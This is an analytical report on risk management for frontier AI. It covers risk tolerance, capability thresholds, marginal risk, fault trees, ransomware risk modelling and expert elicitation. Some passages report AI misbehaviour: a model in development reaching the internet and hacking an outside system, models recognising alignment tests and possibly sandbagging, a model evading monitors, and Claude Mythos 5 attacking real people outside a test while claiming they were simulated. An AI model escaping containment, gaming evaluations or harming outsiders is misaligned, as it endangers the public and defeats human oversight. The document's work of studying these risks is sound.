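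Threat modelling and fishbone analysis both need someone to name the bad outcome before they can be used. Threat modelling starts with an attacker and asks what they want and how they might get it. It is good at finding new routes to a harm that people already fear. It usually assumes a human attacker, but a developer can treat the model as the attacker and ask how it might leave its test environment. Fishbone analysis works backwards from an undesirable event to its possible causes. Koessler and Schuett, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, consider fishbone analysis useful for frontier AI but poorly suited to risks that involve complicated interactions, such as competition between companies.

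A team has to work forwards from the system to find an outcome that nobody has named. Wisakanto and colleagues propose starting with aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, and tracing how each could lead to harm. This method can in principle uncover dangers that appear on no list, but it depends on the team's imagination and on a good catalogue of aspects. Koessler and Schuett warn that catalogues of risks can look complete when they are not. Records of past incidents help only a little, because many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and may favour events that attracted publicity.

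So these methods are more likely to reveal new combinations of familiar elements than a wholly new kind of harm. Such combinations are still worth finding, since the incidents of 2026 were of this kind, involving a capable model, a task and a faulty barrier.

### Recovering the scope from actual use

Defenders of general standards can reply that "no single purpose" exaggerates the problem, because a developer can monitor how people use its model, restrict that use by contract, and describe its own internal use in detail.

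Monitoring works best for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can't see how a published model is used on someone else's computer. If monitoring shows that many customers use a model for medical questions, the developer can add that use to its scope. Monitoring is much weaker against rare and deliberate misuse. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, ten of which come from people planning an attack. A filter that catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would give reviewers about 100,000 alarms a day. Monitoring also finds a use only after it has begun, which is acceptable for a bad medical answer but may be too late for a weapon.

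Contracts partly define the scope of an open-ended product. The retailer can agree to use the model only for sifting applications and to report any new tools it connects to the model, and the supplier can cut it off if it breaks the agreement. For ordinary customers, this provides most of what a statement of intended use would. Contracts do much less to reduce catastrophic risk, because someone who wants to build a weapon will lie about it, and someone who steals the weights never enters into a contract.

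Internal use is the most promising case because the company knows which employees and machines have access to the model, and it chooses the tasks. It can therefore write a scope almost as definite as the pump maker's, and can do so early. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, partly because this reduces the burden. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

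Even a scope for internal use has to extend beyond the company's own staff and servers to its contractors' computers. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model still in development had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) attributes the access to a mistake by an independent company that was testing the model with Meta.

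## Deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable

Once a developer has listed the dangers within its scope, it has to decide how much risk it will accept from each. **Risk tolerance** is the amount of risk an organisation or society is prepared to accept, which it puts into practice through risk criteria. For example, a hospital with very little tolerance for overdoses may set the criterion that an infusion pump must stop automatically when the flow exceeds a certain rate.

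Criteria for acceptable risk take several forms. One is a risk threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other criteria require a company to use the best available technology, reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or obtain the consent of the people affected. Each form reflects an ethical view, though regulators and companies rarely state it. A limit on expected deaths gives priority to total welfare, and a consent rule to individual rights. A company could hardly obtain consent for catastrophic risk from AI, because the victims could include people who have never heard of the model.

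### The tolerance that NIST does not set

The AI RMF does not prescribe a risk tolerance. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, organisations should follow any limits already set by law or their sector, and "should define reasonable risk tolerance" where there are none. In Govern 1.3, NIST also ties the amount of risk management work to the organisation's own tolerance, so a company that tolerates more risk can do less work and still follow the framework.

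This works for the retailer because discrimination law limits what it can choose. A frontier developer has few outside limits to adopt. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where questions about risk tolerance remain unresolved. Catastrophic risk from frontier models is probably such a case.

In the same chapter, NIST is much firmer about AI systems whose risks are unacceptable. It writes that their development and release should stop "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed", and gives three examples of unacceptable risk: serious harm is about to happen, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

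NIST's AI Risk Management Framework says development and deployment should stop when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or catastrophic risks are present, until the risks can be "sufficiently managed". People can observe the first two conditions, at least in principle, but the third depends on what "present" means. If any chance of catastrophe counts, every frontier developer should stop today, because none can rule one out. If only an unacceptable chance counts, each developer has to apply its own risk tolerance, so the guidance adds little to what the company has already decided. NIST does not define "sufficiently managed" either, so it is also unclear when work can resume.

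NIST's sentence could guide a decision without a number, but it needs a test. Safety engineers sometimes use the rule that no single failure shall cause loss of life, which Ziosi and colleagues give as an example of a safety goal. The rule contains no probability, but an engineer can check it by supposing that each part fails in turn. OpenAI applied a similar test in September 2026, when it paused training after an agent broke a written assumption of its safety case. Two people would usually reach the same answer using either rule, but they might not when applying NIST's sentence to a new frontier model.

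Even without a test, the sentence has some value because it establishes that stopping is a normal part of risk management and covers development as well as release. An employee can cite it to argue for delaying a training run, but a manager who believes the company is managing the risk well enough can also cite it to argue for continuing.

### A proposal for limits set by regulators

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, strongly agree with NIST's principle, but they point out that companies are free to ignore the framework and that NIST doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. They want a regulator to apply the principle instead, by naming the categories of risk and setting a limit for each. Developers would have to show that their activities stay below every limit.

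The proposal would reverse the burden of proof. Under a voluntary framework, a company can continue until someone produces convincing evidence of danger, whereas the proposal would make it stop if there wasn't enough evidence of safety. Makers of nuclear reactors and infant cribs already work under rules of this kind.

Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The figures have no time period, and it is unclear whether they apply to one model, one company or the whole industry. The total risk depends on both the period and the scope. A chance of 1 in 100,000 per day adds up to about 1 in 275 over a year. If ten developers each run a risk of 1 in 100,000, the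 public faces a total risk of about 1 in 10,000.

The proposal also requires evidence that developers may not have. Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence such as tests of a model's behaviour, studies of its internal workings and assessments of the company's safety culture. But they acknowledged in 2024 that research on internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A regulator that strictly enforced their limits then would probably have halted frontier development. Critics could say this proves the limits are unworkable. Supporters could reply that NIST already calls for a halt when a developer cannot manage a catastrophic risk, and that the proposal only makes someone responsible for ordering it.

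### Losses that fall on outsiders

A company can reasonably choose its own tolerance for losses that it would bear itself. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the risk-bearing capacity technique in the standard IEC 31010 specifies how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. If a retailer spends too much on a new warehouse and the venture fails, most of the loss falls on owners who accepted the risk and hoped to profit from it.

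The same reasoning gives poor results when most of the loss would fall on outsiders. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion expects to earn $5 billion from releasing a model, and the release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the public $20 trillion. The developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $200 million and the release looks clearly worthwhile. Even a developer with honest figures and competent staff could therefore decide to release the model, although the public's expected loss is $20 billion.

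The developer's calculation also leaves out benefits to other people. The model might help researchers find medicines worth far more than $20 billion to patients, and Koessler and colleagues note that company revenue may not reflect fundamental scientific advances. A company that considers only its own revenue and costs could therefore be too cautious as well as too bold. It counts only a small part of what is at stake, and the other people affected have no say. Koessler and colleagues see regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set limits for this reason, though they encourage companies to start experimenting without waiting for them.

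Governments have so far left much of the decision to AI companies. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could choose both where to set the thresholds and how to define them, whether by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. Some later laws narrow that freedom.

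### Numerical limits in other industries

Regulators of older industries have often set limits in numbers. The table gives four examples that Koessler and colleagues collected.

| Field | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | No separate figure | Flight hour |
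| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | Plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | Year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | Year |

The aviation limit allows one such failure per billion flight hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so an aircraft that flew day and night at that limit would have one failure in about 114,155 years, a figure that Ziosi and colleagues also give. With 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times, the same rate would allow one failure about every 11 years.

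The unit matters even more for a frontier model because people use it so often. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow about 36 catastrophes a year. A regulator that borrowed the aviation figure would therefore need to change the unit for the limit to protect people.

The UK nuclear figures, which Koessler and colleagues give per plant-year, concern the risk to an individual. Societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people, is a more relevant measure for catastrophic risk. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year, but the likelihoods they accept for an event that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

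Much of the agreement on individual risk probably exists because most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Others looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, or compared nuclear power with coal. Few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Maritime regulators did, using company revenue to measure benefit. They calculated aviation's benefit per expected death and applied that ratio to ships.

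None of these methods gives an obvious answer for AI. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. To keep expected deaths the same for a catastrophe that kills 10 million, it would have to set the limit at 1 in 10 billion a year. No current test of a model can demonstrate a probability that small. A looser limit might be defensible if the benefits of AI are large enough, but someone would have to make that case openly.

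The scope of a limit also changes how strict it is. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. An AI regulator would have to decide whether biological weapons and cyberattacks share one limit or have separate ones. It would also have to choose the period the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit the business cycle, but they note that an attacker could take several years to develop a biological weapon, so the harm would fall outside that period.

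### As low as reasonably practicable

Many risks fall between the two limits in the UK nuclear rules, and the operator must make these "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means reducing a risk until the cost of the next improvement would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The principle comes from the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and has spread to shipping, aerospace and other industries.

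Suppose 1,000 people live near a nuclear plant, and each faces a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. Over 40 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.4. A new valve would halve the risk, preventing 0.2 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £400,000. The operator must fit the valve if it costs £300,000, and probably also if it costs £600,000, because that exceeds the benefit but not grossly. The operator could refuse if the valve cost £50 million.

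ALARP is attractive for frontier AI because it would require developers to adopt better safeguards as researchers invent them, whereas a developer that has met a fixed limit has no further reason to improve. Critics in other industries object that the principle is vague, encourages excessive caution and discourages innovation. In frontier AI, the vagueness could also allow too little caution, because a developer could argue that a six-month delay is grossly disproportionate while its competitors carry on.

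A nuclear plant whose risk is above the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 cannot operate until the risk comes down, however much that costs. An AI developer that adopted the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle without an upper limit could accept a very large risk simply because reducing it was expensive.

### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

Frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead of numerical limits on risk. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a person without scientific training enough help to make a known biological weapon, and tests each new model for signs of it. If a model has the ability, the developer adds safeguards, such as stronger protection of the weights, before continuing.

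Capability thresholds have practical advantages. A developer can measure how well a model answers questions about laboratory work much more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a biological attack, for which there is little historical data. The developer can also run these tests without secret information. Governments know more about terrorist groups and their intentions, while AI companies know more about their models, so neither can make a full risk estimate alone. With a threshold, staff also know in advance when they must act.

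The main weakness is that a model's ability is only one part of the risk, so the risk can change while the model's test score stays the same. Suppose five groups a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and each has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year. If 50 groups try, it rises to 1 a year. If companies that sell synthetic DNA then screen their orders and stop nine out of ten attempts, it falls back to 0.1.

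A capability threshold can be too strict or too lenient. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so, and warned that this could make thresholds too strict. For catastrophic risk, thresholds that are too lenient are more worrying. For example, when a developer publishes a model's weights, many more people gain access to the same abilities, including people the developer would have banned from its own service, but the model does not cross any new capability threshold.

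The thresholds are also hard to compare with each other. In their 2025 comparison of company frameworks with standards, Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether a company's tiers for different dangers represented similar levels of risk. Anthropic was among the most explicit about the origin of its levels, which it modelled loosely on US biosafety levels for laboratories. But a laboratory's level depends on which organism it handles, and nobody has an equivalent classification for the knowledge a model contains. If a "high" rating for cyberattacks represents ten times the risk of a "high" rating for biological weapons, a company will spend too much of its safety budget on the lesser danger.

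Koessler and colleagues propose keeping capability thresholds but deriving them from limits on risk. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for instance an increase of 1 in 10,000 per year in the chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts would then trace how a model's help could lead to an attack and estimate the level of ability at which the increase would exceed the limit, and the company would set its capability threshold there. The company would rely mainly on capability tests. Risk estimates would inform its decisions but not determine them, because they are still unreliable.

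Deriving thresholds in this way gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest countering this by bringing in outside assessors and splitting the problem among different assessors. One might estimate how much a model helps an attacker obtain a pathogen, and another how much the model helps the attacker release it. An assessor who sees only one part finds it harder to steer the total towards a convenient answer.

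A company that sets a capability threshold has already made a guess about risk, because it has judged that the risk below that threshold is acceptable. Writing down an unreliable estimate of that risk may make the guess look more precise than it is, but it lets outsiders see the assumptions and dispute them.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers principles and case studies to help companies and governments decide what level of risk is intolerable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it recommends a safety margin, which means acting before a model reaches that level. For example, a developer that believes a model becomes too dangerous at a test score of 80 might add safeguards at 60, because testers may have missed some of the model's ability and users may later find ways to improve it. Ziosi and colleagues found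 that company frameworks often lack such a margin.

Raman and colleagues also propose thresholds for harms that the companies' thresholds seldom cover, including toxicity, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm. Adopting these would bring frontier developers closer to the concerns of the AI RMF, but the harms are hard to measure. The retailer can compare pass rates because its tool makes one kind of decision, whereas a general-purpose model might treat people unfairly in thousands of settings. The safety margin is easier to adopt because a company can add it to its existing thresholds.

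### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that OpenAI used the term explicitly and that Microsoft promised to address the marginal risks of its models. The baseline varies between companies and may be what people can do without AI, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

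There is a good argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Terrorists could attempt a biological attack without a language model, so it would be unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for that entire risk. A model that only repeats public textbooks adds very little danger, however alarming its answers look, and withholding it would deprive people of its benefits while making them almost no safer. Koessler and colleagues therefore think limits should usually apply to marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

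The approach becomes misleading when the baseline moves with each release. Suppose the chance of a certain catastrophe is 1% a year, and a company allows any release that increases the existing risk by no more than 10%. If each release adds the full 10%, the first raises the risk to 1.1% and the second to 1.21%. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6% a year, even though every release passed the company's test.

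Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, following work by Alaga and Chen. Competition between companies can speed it up. If each company uses its rivals' latest models as the baseline, the ten releases might take one year instead of five, and no company will have caused more than a small part of the increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that the problem could get worse if developers also count models they expect their rivals to release. Each could then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

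Percentages can also hide the problem. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% increase in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths, and they recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms. In the example above, the first release adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds about 0.24, although the company would describe both as a 10% increase.

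Like marginal risk, the GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (from the French for "globally at least as good") compares a new system with the present state of the world, but it requires that the new system introduce no more risk than the best existing ones. Ten new systems in a row therefore cannot raise the risk as ten releases did in the example. The standard also becomes stricter as designs improve.

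GAMAB would be harder to apply to AI models. A new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new model is often used alongside older ones, and published weights remain available indefinitely. A developer could release a model exactly as risky as its predecessor and still increase the total risk, because more people would be using such models.

A fixed baseline would solve part of the problem. If the company in the example measured every release against the original 1% and refused to let the risk rise by more than half, it could not make the fifth release, which would bring the risk to 1.61%. Over time, though, it would become hard to know what the risk would have been without AI, because defences and attackers change for other reasons too. A fixed baseline also doesn't settle who may use the permitted increase. If one company's first four releases take most of it, a second company could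 find that even a fairly safe model exceeds the limit. Someone would have to divide the increase between them, and neither company has the authority to do so.

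## Estimating risks that have no accident record

Applying a limit on risk requires an estimate of that risk. The maker of an infusion pump can base its estimate on the accident record of pumps already in hospitals. No such record exists for a biological attack planned with an AI model, or for a model that escapes its developer's control, so developers have to estimate those risks from other evidence.

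### Combining likelihood and severity

Multiplying likelihood by severity is only one way to combine them. Ziosi and colleagues describe IEC 31010 as covering matrices, index scores and probability distributions. The EU's Code of Practice also accepts several formats, with examples ranging from a single word, such as "moderate", to a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros.

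The format can change which risk looks worse. Take two harms, A and B. A would cause 10 units of damage and has a probability of 0.5, so its expected harm is 5. B would cause 1,000,000 units and has a probability of 0.0001, so its expected harm is 100, or 20 times as much. Now score both on a simple risk matrix, multiplying the score for probability by the score for damage:

| Score | Probability | Damage |
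|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.001 | Below 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 5 | Above 0.4 | Above 10,000 |

A scores 5 × 2 = 10 and B scores 1 × 5 = 5, so a company using this matrix would deal with A first. This ranking is wrong because each extra point stands for roughly a tenfold increase, and because the top category is open-ended. B would still score 5 if it caused a billion units of damage. The matrix would rank the two correctly if it had a row for every tenfold step and its users added the scores instead of multiplying them, but somebody would still have to supply the figure of 0.0001.

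A very low accident probability is very hard to check. If an accident's estimated probability is 0.5 per year, a decade of records will show whether the estimate is about right. But to be 95% confident that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 years, an observer would need about 30,000 years of records without one. Airlines can collect that much experience, since 10,000 aircraft flying for three years provide 30,000 aircraft-years, but frontier developers can't, and their models change every few months.

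If the estimate for B could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the true probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, and the expected harm is between 1 and 10,000. B could therefore matter less than A or 2,000 times more. If the low, middle and high values are equally likely, the average expected harm is 3,367, well above the middle estimate of 100, because the high value makes up almost all of the sum. Uncertainty about a rare catastrophe is therefore usually a reason for more concern than the best guess alone would justify.

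### What a model evaluation leaves out

Frontier developers have no accident statistics, but they have many test results. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, its developer knows that the model can do those exercises with those tools and instructions. To turn the score into a probability of harm, the developer also has to know:

1. whether criminals can get the model's help despite its safeguards;
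2. how many would try, and how often;
3. how much better they would do with the model than without it;
4. whether they could complete the parts of an attack that the exercises do not cover;
5. how defenders would respond;
6. how much damage a successful attack would cause.

The score is also less reliable than it looks. Ziosi and colleagues cite research in which small changes to the wording of a prompt or the set-up of a test changed the results considerably. Real tasks often have vague goals and involve other people or AI systems, and tests reproduce these conditions poorly. The third item on the list requires experiments that compare people working with and without the model, but few evaluations include enough participants to be representative. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and in fields such as bioweapons they could themselves be dangerous.

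A company that relies on test scores alone can tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold and add safeguards in response, but it cannot tell how much those safeguards reduce the risk or whether the reduction is enough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason for trying to estimate risk directly.

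### Fault trees and event trees

Other industries have long had to estimate the chance of accidents they have rarely or never seen. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could use. They concluded that the techniques "will certainly not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI, but that it would be a mistake to skip the straightforward step of reviewing them.

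Nuclear engineers combine two kinds of diagram. The first, a **fault tree**, starts with an unwanted event, such as a model in training reaching the live internet unnoticed, and works backwards to its causes. For this to happen, the network must have a gap and the monitoring must fail. The gap could come from a wrong setting (say, a 2% chance per training run) or an unknown software flaw (3%). The chance of at least one gap is 2% plus 3%, minus the 0.06% chance of both, or 4.94%. If monitoring misses one escape in ten, the chance of an unnoticed escape is about 0.5%.

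An **event tree** starts where the fault tree ends and works forwards. Once the model is on the internet, it might attack an outside system (20%), the attack might succeed (30%), and the damage might spread beyond the first victim (10%). Multiplying these gives 0.6%. Multiplying that by the 0.5% chance from the fault tree that the model gets onto the internet gives the chance that a training run ends in spreading damage, about 1 in 30,000.

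All these figures are invented, but the structure still shows where a better estimate would matter most. It also shows that the calculation assumes the network gap and the failure of monitoring are independent. Engineers can often assume this of a valve and an alarm, but a model able to find a gap may also be able to avoid the monitor. If monitoring misses half of such escapes instead of a tenth, the final risk rises fivefold, to about 1 in 6,700.

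Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) try to adjust these methods to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors using their framework search forwards from a system's capabilities and trace pathways backwards from a harm. They also consider how harm can grow along a pathway, for example when small effects accumulate or an adversary exploits them. Assessors follow a workbook and record their reasons for each judgement, which makes it easier for someone else to find a bad assumption but does not make the judgement more accurate.

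A fuller **risk model** (not an AI model) connects a specific hazard to a specific harm and estimates every step. Campos and colleagues, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, wanted developers to use such models to work out how a danger could lead to harm. Rodriguez and colleagues, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, look for the most expensive steps in a cyberattack and estimate how far AI lowers their cost. This focus is sensible because help with an easy step changes little.

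### A risk model for ransomware

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models of cybercrime and published one in detail. That model covers gangs of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts its files, and demands payment to unlock the files and keep the data private.

The researchers first estimated what the yearly damage would be without significant use of AI. The table gives their estimates, with low and high values at the 5th and 95th percentiles.

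| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

To estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, the researchers divided an attack into nine steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. They put the chance of getting in at 60%, of running malicious code at 50%, and of gaining an administrator's powers at 70%. The other six steps had chances between 65% and 90%. An attack has to succeed at every step, so they multiplied the nine figures and got 6.4%. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would then succeed 128 times. At about $0.8 million per successful attack, the total is $102 million a year.

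The inputs vary in quality. The figures for ransoms and recovery costs come from industry surveys, while the number of gangs comes from a chain of assumptions. The researchers started with 700 criminal groups and individuals, assumed 200 were gangs of the right kind, and then took 40% of those, 40% of the remainder and finally 29%.

The estimate for the number of attempts is even weaker. Murray and colleagues calculated it three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model uses 6.4%. Using 6.4% instead would have raised them to about 550 and 625, both above the model's high estimate. Readers could not have found this inconsistency if the researchers had only rated the risk "moderate".

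The researchers next estimated what AI adds. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For each task, the experts estimated how the inputs would change if criminals had an AI system able to solve it. Each expert made about 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. This is a form of the **Delphi method**, which lets experts learn from each other's reasons while still answering separately.

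The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities such as the number of gangs, and they disagreed more as the tasks became harder. Some estimates were careless. One expert's figure for criminals with AI was a third of the same expert's figure for criminals without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every task.

Because the process was so slow, Murray and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. These supplied the estimates for the other eight risk models, and also a second set for the ransomware model. The researchers drew 100,000 random combinations of the simulated experts' estimates and calculated the yearly damage for each:

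| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

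In two of the other risk models, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI would reduce the damage. The researchers think this was partly an artefact. The simulated experts tended to give narrow ranges where the original estimates had allowed for rare, very large losses, which lowered the average.

The ransomware model assumes that criminals have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not adapt. Safeguards and adaptation would both matter for a real decision. The model also cannot estimate the risk from a new kind of attack, because multiplying a baseline of zero attacks by any amount of help from AI still gives zero. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

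Ransomware was also a favourable case, because it is a common crime and the estimate could be checked against records. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, the estimate implied about $600 million a year in ransom payments, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. A model of an AI-assisted pandemic would need the same kinds of input, but there is no comparable total to check its estimate against.

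### How far to trust expert judgement

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert judgement to estimate power plant risks as a precedent for doing the same with AI. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because nuclear experts judge the failure of pumps and pipes that have been in service for decades, whereas nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Touzet and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure or a much-discussed theoretical danger.

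A much larger Delphi study shows how hard such answers are to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Their examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

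Eighteen independent risks of 10% would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2031. The experts may believe that, or they may think the same few events would count under several headings. Many may also choose 10% when they mean "unlikely but worrying". The two examples also differ greatly in severity, since a severe cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The study is useful for showing which risks experts rank highest, but a developer shouldn't put its 10% figures directly into a risk model.

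Simulated experts cost less than human experts and agree with each other more, but that agreement can be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question. Their average answer was 10.2%, and nine out of ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human experts showed no such agreement. Newer models' answers varied less than those of older models. The models have probably learned from much of the same text, so 241 similar answers may provide little more evidence than one. The answers also rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and it is unclear whether this reflects better judgement.

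### Models that suspect a test

Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which start with an expert's opinion and adjust it as evidence arrives. Suppose a developer's experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage its users' work. The developer has a test that flags 80% of models that would do so and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the new model passes, their estimate falls from 10% to 2.4%.

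The calculation depends on the model behaving in the test as it would in real use, which has become doubtful. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

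A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily change what it does. Anthropic tried to measure the connection by examining the model's internal workings during automated tests of its behaviour. It found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures do not show how the choices changed, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it thinks the situation is not real.

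If models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, a pass is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose most saboteurs recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 30% of them. A model that passes then still has an 8% chance of being a saboteur, only slightly lower than the 10% chance before the test.

During a hacking test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour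 as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real.

If a model may behave better when a situation looks like a test, good results are much weaker evidence of safety, though bad results remain informative. This is a problem for any framework that relies on measurement, including the Measure function of the NIST framework and the companies' capability thresholds, because developers mostly use tests to show that a model is safe enough to release. Tests of ability are somewhat less affected than tests of behaviour, since a model cannot solve a problem beyond its ability just because the problem looks like a test. It could, however, fail on purpose and stay below a threshold.

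Developers can make tests more realistic, study actual use, and rely more on barriers that work regardless of the model's goals, such as a physically separate network. They can also follow Cheema's advice and measure how much a model's behaviour changes when a situation looks like a test, which would at least show how far to discount a good result. The Berkeley profile has guidance for risks that nobody can measure yet.

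### Numbers or words

A company might therefore prefer to describe its risks in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does so for the danger that its models pursue harmful aims of their own. The company argues that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It gives four separate arguments, including ones based on its experience with earlier models and on its behaviour tests, and on each it judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

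Describing these risks in words avoids implying that the company knows more than it does. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on earlier critics of risk scoring, warn that numbers can hide uncertainty and make estimates seem more precise than they are, especially when used to compare very different dangers. Once a figure such as $103 million appears in a table, readers tend to remember it and forget the range around it. Some harms, such as human rights violations, may not fit on a numerical scale at all.

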